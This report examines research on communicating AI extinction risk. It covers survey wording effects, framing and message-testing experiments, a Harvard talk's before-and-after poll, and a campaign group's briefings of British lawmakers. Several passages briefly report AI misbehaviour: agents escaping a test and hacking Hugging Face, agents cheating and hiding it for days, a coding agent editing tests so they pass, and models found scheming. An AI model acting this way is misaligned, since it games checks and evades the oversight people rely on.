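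The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the answers as a whole changed less. Across the three versions, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance ranged from 41 to 51 percent. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent, and a modest shift can move the median from one to the other.

Some changes of wording have no visible effect. Grace and colleagues also gave researchers two definitions of AI safety research, one of which added work on biased AI models as an example. Researchers wanted society to prioritise the field about equally under both definitions.

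### "By what year?" and "How likely by this year?"

Wording made a much larger difference to forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. One way to ask a researcher for a forecast is to fix the probability and ask for the year ("By what year is there a 50 percent chance?"). The other is to fix the year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). Someone who answers "2045" to the first question should answer "50 percent" if asked about 2045.

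AI Impacts asked its respondents when they expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Half were asked to name the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and they put the 50 percent date 17 years away. The other half were asked for the probability by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and they put the 50 percent date 34 years away. The widely reported date of 2047 comes from giving both halves equal weight.

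The first survey, in 2016, had already found that format affected the answers to every prediction question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the two formats as logically equivalent except for the points they sample, and notes that earlier research doesn't clearly show which is more accurate.

Nobody has established why the formats disagree, but people probably don't have a probability in mind for every year. They have to work out an answer when asked, and the format affects how they do it. Asking for the year of a 50 or 90 percent chance invites a researcher to picture the machine arriving and then find a date for it. Asking for a probability lets her express doubt at every date. Suppose she says 20 percent within 10 years, 35 percent within 20 and 60 percent within 50. A straight line between her last two answers reaches 50 percent after 38 years, but she might have said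 "about 2040" if asked for a date. AI Impacts used smooth curves instead of straight lines, but it also had to estimate many people's 50 percent dates from their answers about other years.

The gap was even larger when AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do all tasks and others when machines would be able to do all occupations. Researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do all occupations at about the same time as all tasks, or earlier.

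Grace and colleagues are careful about calling the 69-year difference between the answers to the two questions a framing effect. Before the occupations question, researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over especially late. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem distant. Only the tasks question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Because researchers were randomly assigned, the difference can be attributed to the questions and instructions together, but not to the word "occupations" alone.

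Fixed-date and fixed-probability questions don't always disagree so much. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both to ask when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. The medians were:

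| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How likely by 2034? | 25% | 30% |
| How likely by 2100? | 70% | 60% |
| By what year is there a 50% chance? | 2050 | 2050 |
| By what year is there a 90% chance? | 2100 | 2075 |

The answers are least consistent for the distant future. The typical member of the public gave a probability of 60 percent by 2100 when asked for a probability, but when asked for a date, said the probability would reach 90 percent by 2075.

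At least part of this comes from the answer options. Respondents who had to name a year couldn't choose "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts too early. In a separate question, the public's median probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 25 percent. Someone who gives that answer can't consistently name a year by which the chance reaches 90 percent, because they think it will never exceed 75 percent, but the format required them to name one.

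Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. These dates did not differ significantly between the question formats, even though the survey was not much smaller than the AI Impacts sample for high-level machine intelligence. So asking "by what year" doesn't always halve the predicted wait. The effect may depend on the subject, or on how researchers turn three answers into a curve.

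The most extreme wording effect comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. For scale, one millionth of 5 percent is 1 in 20 million. According to AI Impacts, the people who gave the low estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". The examples may have taught them how to express small probabilities, or may have prompted them to give small ones.

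Katja Grace doubts that AI researchers who put the risk at 5 percent mean something tiny. A researcher whose true estimate is one in a million would presumably round it to 0 or 1, not 5. Many also answered 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny numbers. People who have thought a lot about the subject have had time to compare AI with other rare dangers, and they give slightly higher estimates than the rest.

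These replies address rounding well, but they are less effective against the possibility that many respondents have no settled number and construct one from cues in the question. The 5 percent figure is therefore much less precise than it looks. Grace partly accepts this objection, since she lists inconsistency between wordings among the survey's serious limitations.

### Whether extinction stories distract from other harms

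The experiments above changed the question. Others keep the question the same and change what people read beforehand, usually by emphasising a different danger. Critics of AI disagree about whether stories about extinction draw attention away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and other problems that already exist. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

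Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't change their predictions to fit the results.

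Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject matter but not in writing quality.

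Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated "capability", or how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this measure combined different things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed average ratings.

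| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would be significant by chance even if all 69 were false.

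The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible, raising the average answer by 0.28 on the five-step scale. The same rise would occur if 28 of every 100 people moved up one step and nobody else changed their answer. Even this result depended on the scale. The third experiment also measured capability from 1 to 10, and the rise of 0.31 on that scale was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

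People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower (−0.42), which is the only result that suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance (corrected P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, so the drop was probably a fluke, or at least not a reliable effect. Hoes and Gilardi say in their results that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which describes the findings better than the unqualified "do not distract" in their title.

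Participants in every group of the third experiment, including those who saw five headlines about the end of humanity, also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

But critics who complain of distraction are often thinking of newspapers, research budgets and parliaments, where time or money spent on one subject is unavailable for another. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them. The first two experiments did include a ranking, but the article's test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. The study therefore gives good grounds to doubt that a few extinction headlines make readers care less about deepfakes, but little evidence on whether ministers who spend time on superintelligence will still have time for deepfakes.

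### Why some campaigners want to talk about jobs and children

Campaigners have a more practical question, which is what to say if they want governments to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise them to begin with harms that are close to people's own lives. They do take extinction seriously. Their case has four main premises:

1. Politicians will stand up to the technology industry only if voters treat AI as a pressing issue, and at present voters rank it low.
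2. Warnings about extinction won't change that, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.
3. People do respond to dangers they can connect with themselves, such as losing a job or having a child who confides in a chatbot.
4. Rules introduced because of those dangers, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, can also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

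The psychology in the second premise comes from research on other topics, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion although it was about mass death in a nuclear war. They answer that nuclear destruction was not remote from human experience, because viewers knew about Hiroshima and millions had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, the obstacle is a lack of precedent rather than a refusal to think about death, and one alarming incident with AI could weaken it.

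For the third premise, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each person saw a typical message three or four times.

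Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest, with weapons of mass destruction in between. Those weapons are also a catastrophic danger, but people can picture them, so the scale of a harm may not be what puts people off. The abstract's claim that existential risk did worst "across all demographics" is overstated, because it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

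Like any forced-choice test, this one only ranks the messages, so a message about extinction could persuade many people and still lose to one about jobs. The test had no control group, so it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. It also didn't measure whether people signed anything or wrote to anyone. Participants judged which messages would move them, and people are often poor judges of that. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt those judgments. Participants there cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to political action, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

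A British trial came closer to measuring action and found messages about jobs less effective. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements, ran a preregistered, randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. A technology founder describes the trial in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

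The perfect 100 for environmental harm suggests that the index sets the best theme at 100 and scores the others relative to it. If so, the gap between 14 and 100 could be large or small in practice. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much better evidence than a stated intention. But the post gives only this overall share, and the petition would be evidence against extinction messages only if people who read them signed less often than other participants.

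Social Change Lab planned eight groups for each experiment in its funding proposal, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*. If the British trial followed this plan, each group had about 430 people, enough to detect fairly modest differences in how many people signed.

The forum post also draws a poor comparison between two real campaigns. About 300 people attended the largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching through London, and the residents might have opposed a warehouse or a quarry near their homes just as strongly.

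If warning about environmental harm is the best way to get people to act, the fourth premise becomes harder to defend. Voters angry about water use may demand limits on data centres, and a company could comply with those limits and still build an AI it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns about everyday harms may lead only to age limits for chatbots. They think campaigners can prevent this by presenting each harm as a sign that AI as a whole needs regulation, but none of these experiments tested whether people persuaded by one harm go on to support rules against another.

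A risk can also be close in time. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Menon and Zhang told Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, with the date assigned randomly. A fourth group heard no date. People told that such AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. This kind of closeness seems to add little to people's alarm, even when the risk is as ordinary as losing a job.

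### The case for naming the gravest risk

Nate Soares gives nearly the opposite advice in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thinks people who fear extinction should say so openly and often, even if they work in AI policy. Soares is president of MIRI, which has long warned about superintelligence.

His main premise is that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take a danger seriously if the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. On this view, a campaigner who talks about jobs while privately worrying about extinction gives listeners no reason to think extinction deserves their attention.

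Another argument is that if the aim is a treaty on superintelligence, somebody will eventually have to explain why one is needed, and a public that has heard only about jobs will be unprepared. Voters may also feel misled if they later learn what the campaigners were really worried about.

The experiments with written messages barely test Soares's premise, because headlines don't convey tone of voice. An experiment could test it by having an actor deliver the same words about extinction confidently to one random group and apologetically to another. Hoes and Gilardi's results offer him modest support, since direct talk of existential risk made readers find it more plausible without reliably reducing their concern about other harms.

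The two sides may also be addressing different audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise many voters, while Soares explicitly includes people who talk to policymakers. The forum post accepts that distinction and praises the campaign group ControlAI for winning over British parliamentarians with warnings about extinction.

### Concern, support for rules, and action

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different measures as the same. Hoes and Gilardi measured how plausible and serious people thought the harms were. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, and Social Change Lab measured willingness to act and collected signatures. An extinction message could raise concern, as it did in Hoes and Gilardi's study, and still produce few signatures, because people who think the world may end don't necessarily believe a petition will help.

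Support for regulation may not require much fear. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a message about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round people supported six proposed policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If this holds more widely, a campaign for a particular law might not need to settle the argument about extinction first.

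The same focus groups suggest a compromise between Trippenbach's and Soares's approaches. In the first round, the script quoted warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second, it described how OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story made catastrophic risks believable to people who would otherwise have dismissed them as fearmongering. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then telling the Hugging Face story, and only then raising catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it.

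This result fits the idea that extinction messages are weakened by the lack of a precedent, but the comparison was not randomised. The second script also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious gives no numbers for the "sizable" effect, and as a message-testing firm it has some interest in finding a message that works.

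None of these experiments isolates the effect of describing AI as a competition between nations. Engagious comes closest, observing that conservatives worried more than liberals about China obtaining advanced chips, and that some conservative men feared American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. A researcher would have to randomly assign some people to hear AI described as a race, and others not, to learn whether that description makes people want more safety rules or fewer.

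### The questions nobody recorded

All of this research measures people's answers to researchers' questions. A speaker would also want to know what listeners will ask, and whether a talk about misuse prompts different questions from a talk about loss of control. We found no experiment that varied the framing of a talk and recorded the audience's questions, though one may exist.

Engagious quotes only one question, from a woman who had heard the case for new rules: "Who's regulating the regulators?" Her question shows that an argument for regulation can raise doubts about the regulator, but not how often it does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event, where everyone heard the same talk and the last 13 minutes or so were audience questions. The analysis covers only the survey answers, not the audience's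 questions.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run online. Researchers could record two versions of a talk by the same speaker, assign each participant to one at random, and have everyone type the question they would most like to ask. Coders who didn't know which version a participant had watched would sort the questions by subject and, where possible, by whether the person seemed to be objecting, asking for facts or wondering what to do. The experiment would also collect questions from people who never raise their hands in a real question session.

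A live version would be harder, because the first question can set the subject for the rest. The researchers would have to randomise whole events instead of individuals, and would probably need dozens of events. They could get more data from each event by having everyone write a question on a card before anyone asked one aloud.

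## How views change at a public talk

Participants in the framing experiments mostly read a few lines on a screen, while people at a public talk listen to an argument for much longer and hear someone question it. Surveying the audience before and after shows whether their answers change, but there is usually no comparison group. The most detailed study of this kind covers the Harvard event of 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares of MIRI presented the case from his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

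### What the audience heard

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. He asked the audience to imagine mad scientists who breed extremely intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of robots, factories and weapons, according to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. People might laugh at first, he argued, but they should worry once the crabs start to show progress. The comparison illustrates his claim that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody knows what goes on inside.

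Soares also argued that training gives a system drives that only roughly match what its developers want. Humans evolved a drive for sex because it led to reproduction, but then they invented birth control. Similarly, a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests will sometimes change the tests instead of fixing the program. Soares thinks a similar mismatch in a superintelligence could kill everyone. He wants to halt work on superintelligence but keep self-driving cars, medical AI and even chatbots.

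Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human goals than earlier kinds of AI. Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided, although nobody on stage was there to defend the opposite view.

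### How the answers moved

People answered the same questions on an anonymous online poll before and after the event. The main one was AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". People picked one of seven ranges (under 5 percent, 5–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–95 or above 95) instead of writing a number.

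Like the assumption that Dietterich criticised in the AI Impacts survey, this one can raise estimates, because a listener who expects governments to step in has to ignore that expectation when answering. It also rules out the halt that Soares recommends, so a listener who left the talk convinced that a halt is achievable could not lower her estimate for that reason.

Eighty-nine people answered both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which the paper's abstract gives as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, the midpoints of those ranges. The mean, which Kestin and Soares also calculated from midpoints, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

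The mean is a better guide to the size of the change than the median, which can jump a whole range when only a few people cross a boundary. The ranges are also so wide that a move from 59 to 61 percent counts as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 61 to 79 percent counts as no change. The share of people who put the risk at 40 percent or more rose from 57 to 65 percent, a net gain of seven people.

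Of the 89 people in the audience, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher range the second time, and 6 chose a lower one. After the event, Kestin and Soares also asked how much people had previously heard or read about the arguments for existential risk. The last column below is the number of people in each group multiplied by their average shift.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift (points) | People × shift |
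|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 | +180 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 | +310 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 | +96 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −40 |

The last column adds up to 546, an average rise of 6.2 points across these 88 people. The 89th person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, must have moved up, because the table includes only 28 of the 29 people who did. A move of one range in the middle of the scale would add 20 points to the total and bring the average to 6.4, which is the difference between the two means.

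People with little prior familiarity had the largest average shift, but more than half of the total shift came from those with moderate familiarity. The 12 of them who moved up rose by at least 25 points on average, so several must have moved up two or more ranges.

The other measures also rose. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk should be a global priority was already 93 percent before the event, which left little room for a rise, and it reached 96 percent afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. Average confidence in the probability estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase (0.80 points) among people with little prior familiarity.

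Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had updated their beliefs. But the correlation was weak (0.29), and a persuasive speaker can make people more confident whether or not he is right.

### How much of the result holds up

Without a control group, a study can't rule out that people would have changed their answers anyway. This is less of a concern over one evening than over several months, because little else could have pushed so many people in the same direction during the event. Chance is also a poor explanation. If each of the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, 29 or more would go up less than once in ten thousand events.

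The finding that the event raised people's answers therefore holds up, but the apparent fall among experts does not. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, and if each was equally likely to go up or down, there was a one in four chance that both would go down. Kestin and Soares call the evidence weak but still suggest that experts were better able to engage with points like Kestin's about language models. They may be right, but a fall based on two people's answers doesn't need an explanation.

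People may also change their answers out of politeness, since anyone could guess after an hour with Soares which answer he hoped for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and say that anonymity reduces but doesn't remove it. They also report that the data are 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting explanation than if rises and falls were equally likely. That ratio is evidence against chance, but it doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness, since both would produce mostly rises.

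It is plausible that people more familiar with the arguments changed their estimates less, because they had less to learn from hearing them again. The groups also started with similar estimates, so the more familiar people had about as much room to raise theirs. But attendees reported their familiarity only after the talk, and how much their estimates had changed may have influenced their answers. For example, people whose estimates had just jumped may have decided that they had known very little before. This could explain part of the pattern, and asking about familiarity before the talk would have avoided this problem.

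We can infer little about the general public from the size of the shift, because the audience was unusual. Harvard's announcement gave the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", and opened by saying that the race to build such AI had put humanity on the path to extinction. People who dismiss the idea had little reason to come. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 poll in which 70 percent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. Only four of the 89 people were undergraduates. A more sceptical audience could have shifted further, but might also have been harder to persuade.

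About half of the attendees are missing from the comparison. Of roughly 180 people, 40 completed only the survey before the event, 24 only the one afterwards, and about 27 neither. If none of these 91 people changed their minds, the average rise across all attendees was about 3 points. Their estimates would have had to fall by more than 6 points on average to cancel the rise. That seems unlikely, although people who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave without filling in the second survey.

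Both authors were also on stage, Soares as the speaker and Kestin as the moderator. That is a reason to be careful with their interpretation, though not to distrust their counts, and they are open about most of the study's weaknesses. They conclude that such an event can "meaningfully shift risk perceptions", but they measured answers only once after the talk, as the event was ending.

### The questions from the audience

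A recording of the event is online, but no transcript of the audience's questions seems to be public. The Tech mentions one question, about explainable AI, the field that tries to work out how AI systems reach their conclusions. Soares replied that the field is moving too slowly to keep up with new AI systems. The newspaper doesn't identify who asked, so the question may have come from Kestin.

Even a complete transcript would be a poor guide to what the audience wanted to know. Kestin had collected common questions and put them to Soares first. Listeners who came with those questions no longer needed to ask them, so the most obvious objections may be missing from the final 13 minutes. Kestin may also have prompted new questions, such as whether language models absorb human values, and he may have encouraged other doubters to speak by treating objections as reasonable. The first effect would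 reduce the number of audience questions and the other two would increase it, and one event can't show which was strongest.

Kestin's list might be more informative than the session, because his colleagues supplied their questions before the talk. But it would reflect the concerns of academics and AI safety specialists more than those of the retired people and other non-academics who made up much of the audience.

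### When the other side is on stage

An audience can also become less convinced of the risk. At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 percentage points against the motion.

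That swing is too small to show that the sceptics had the better arguments. The voting system reportedly failed, and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so different people may have answered the second time. A vote for or against a motion can also miss large changes in opinion, because someone whose estimate of the risk falls from 60 to 20 percent may still think that AI poses a threat and vote the same way. Still, a two-hour debate with capable opponents produced nothing like the rise at Harvard, which suggests that Soares might have moved fewer people if he had debated someone like LeCun.

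### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, began running before-and-after surveys in December 2022. In its first study, 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

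The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items, each shown to 50 people. The average estimate rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 points. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, which called for shutting down AI development, produced the largest rise. Average concern also rose, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Both studies also included an open question, which according to the Existential Risk Observatory asked participants to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. "Robots" and "computers" counted as mentions of AI, but "technology" did not. Depending on the item, about 30 to 52 percent of participants in the April study showed what the Observatory calls increased awareness, which generally meant that they mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher than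 before.

Straight after an article about AI and extinction, the open question is a poor measure of salience, since a participant may write "AI" only because she has just read about it. The first answers are therefore more interesting. The share who mentioned AI before reading or watching anything rose from 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178 percent, but it is 78 percent.)

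The Observatory also suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since items from *The Economist* and CNN raised awareness more than those from Fox News. But the items also differed in content. The Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while the CNN item featured Stuart Russell explaining why experiments should pause. To test the effect of trust, researchers would have to show the same video under different logos.

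More recently, Noah Wilson ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Fifty-two percent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 percent became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. It is unclear how many would say the same a month later.

### Whether the change lasts

The Observatory did not contact its participants again, though it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Studies of persuasion on other subjects suggest the share may be lower. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a chatbot that tried to change their minds on a political issue, and the researchers compared them with a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

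Less of the change in attitudes remained after a longer wait. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports on 2,782 people who rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after a conversation. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of AI persuaders from 12.9 points to 1.9.

If Harvard's rise of 6.4 points faded at the rate found in the one-month study, between 2.3 and 2.7 points would remain after a month. At the rate for human persuaders in the longer study, less than half a point would remain by the following winter. The effect of a talk might last longer than that of an online chat, since people who spend an evening on a subject may go on to read the book. About half of the AI researchers whom Gates interviewed reported a lasting effect on their beliefs months later, but this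 is weaker evidence than if they had given the same changed answer twice.

A follow-up survey at Harvard would now need a control group far more than the original did, because the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown have all happened since March. If the audience's estimates are still high, that news could be the reason. Only a comparison with similar people who missed the talk could show how much of the rise was due to Soares.

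## What lawmakers and their staff ask

A lawmaker who changes their mind can propose a bill or order a company's head to testify, while people who did so at the Harvard talk could only vote or donate differently. Campaigners therefore make an effort to brief lawmakers in private. Most of the evidence on what lawmakers ask in these briefings comes from the campaigners' own notes. Press reports of hearings are easier to check, but a politician at a hearing is also speaking to voters and may ask a question because the answer will look good on television.

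### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI wants to stop companies from developing superintelligence, and its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez has published two accounts of briefing British politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers the period up to mid-May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* extends the account to February 2026 and includes the earlier meetings in its totals.

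| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentarians | More than 70 people | 126 introductory briefings |
| Staff only | 8 meetings | 14 introductory briefings |
| House of Commons | Just over a third | 42% |
| House of Lords | About a third | 35% |
| Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures | Just under a third | 22% |

García Martínez had no contacts in Parliament, so she cold-emailed people there, offering 45-minute meetings, and kept writing to those who didn't answer. The people who accepted are not a representative sample of Parliament, because she began by looking for members interested in AI, and supporters later introduced her to colleagues, presumably ones they expected to be sympathetic.

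García Martínez estimates that 80–85 percent of the parliamentarians in the first period were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot now and then for simple jobs such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but had little time to learn. She doesn't mention a questionnaire, so the percentage is probably her own impression.

One in three of the lawmakers she met in that period publicly backed ControlAI's campaign statement. Staff and MPs had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", yet more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. Politicians can sign the part about extinction without believing that AI might wipe out humanity, because it says only that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. But signing does commit them to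 calling superintelligent AI a danger to national and global security and asking the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

All of this is an advocacy group's account of its own success. Outsiders can check who has publicly backed the statement, but not how many people ControlAI met or what those people knew and asked. The closest thing to an external assessment is a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, but it isn't independent. The post discloses that both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI supplied data and had the chance to comment on the draft.

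The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. It counts 125 signatories for ControlAI by 5 May 2026, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to reach 246. But fast recruitment is weak evidence that supporters found the arguments convincing.

The assessment also reports more than 160 meetings and a signing rate of about 48.5 percent among politicians who hadn't already backed the campaign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce 78 signatures, so roughly 47 of the 125 people probably signed without a meeting or before theirs started. The rate also seems to have risen. If a third of the first 70 politicians signed, about 54 of the next 90, or 60 percent, must have signed. García Martínez may have become better at explaining the danger, but she also says that recruitment became easier once 40 or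 50 politicians had signed. Some who signed later may therefore have been persuaded more by trust in a colleague than by the briefing.

### Objections from people who doubt the danger

García Martínez heard some objections often and others from only one person, so her reports show which beliefs exist among politicians but not how common each one is.

Some parliamentarians told her that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investment. Her own opening had usually prompted this objection, because she had just shown them the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, who include company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. She replies that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees have risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

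That is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, because people don't usually give up a fortune to promote a former employer. It doesn't show that the warnings are correct, and employees who resign in alarm are likely to be the most worried. Events in 2026 made the answer stronger. Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei asked for the government to be given the power to halt AI development temporarily, and said Anthropic had delayed training a new model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, so it no longer needed the warnings to raise that money, though a listed company still has an interest in its share price.

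A different suspicion is that executives believe in the danger and exploit it. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who complained on 30 September that executives warn of a product out of control and then deny responsibility for it. He also accused them of seeking an exemption from competition law and wanting to write the regulations themselves. García Martínez's reply doesn't address this suspicion, because Hawley can accept that the executives are sincere and still distrust what they ask for.

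Other people think chatbots are too weak to be dangerous. One politician's staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" García Martínez attributes this view to people's limited and unimpressive experience with AI. She responds with examples of worrying behaviour, such as tests in which Apollo Research found AI models "scheming", or deceiving people in pursuit of other goals. She also jokes that one robot doing a backflip persuades people better than a polished pitch.

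The tests are a better answer than the backflip, which shows that machines have become agile but may leave the listener picturing a robot when the speaker is worried about software. By the autumn of 2026, speakers also had an example from outside the laboratory. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators how about 700 OpenAI agents took part in compromising Hugging Face. He said that agents in the same test had found ways to cheat and spent days trying to conceal it. His testimony makes it hard to believe that AI is good only for recipes, although hacking a company is still far from killing everyone.

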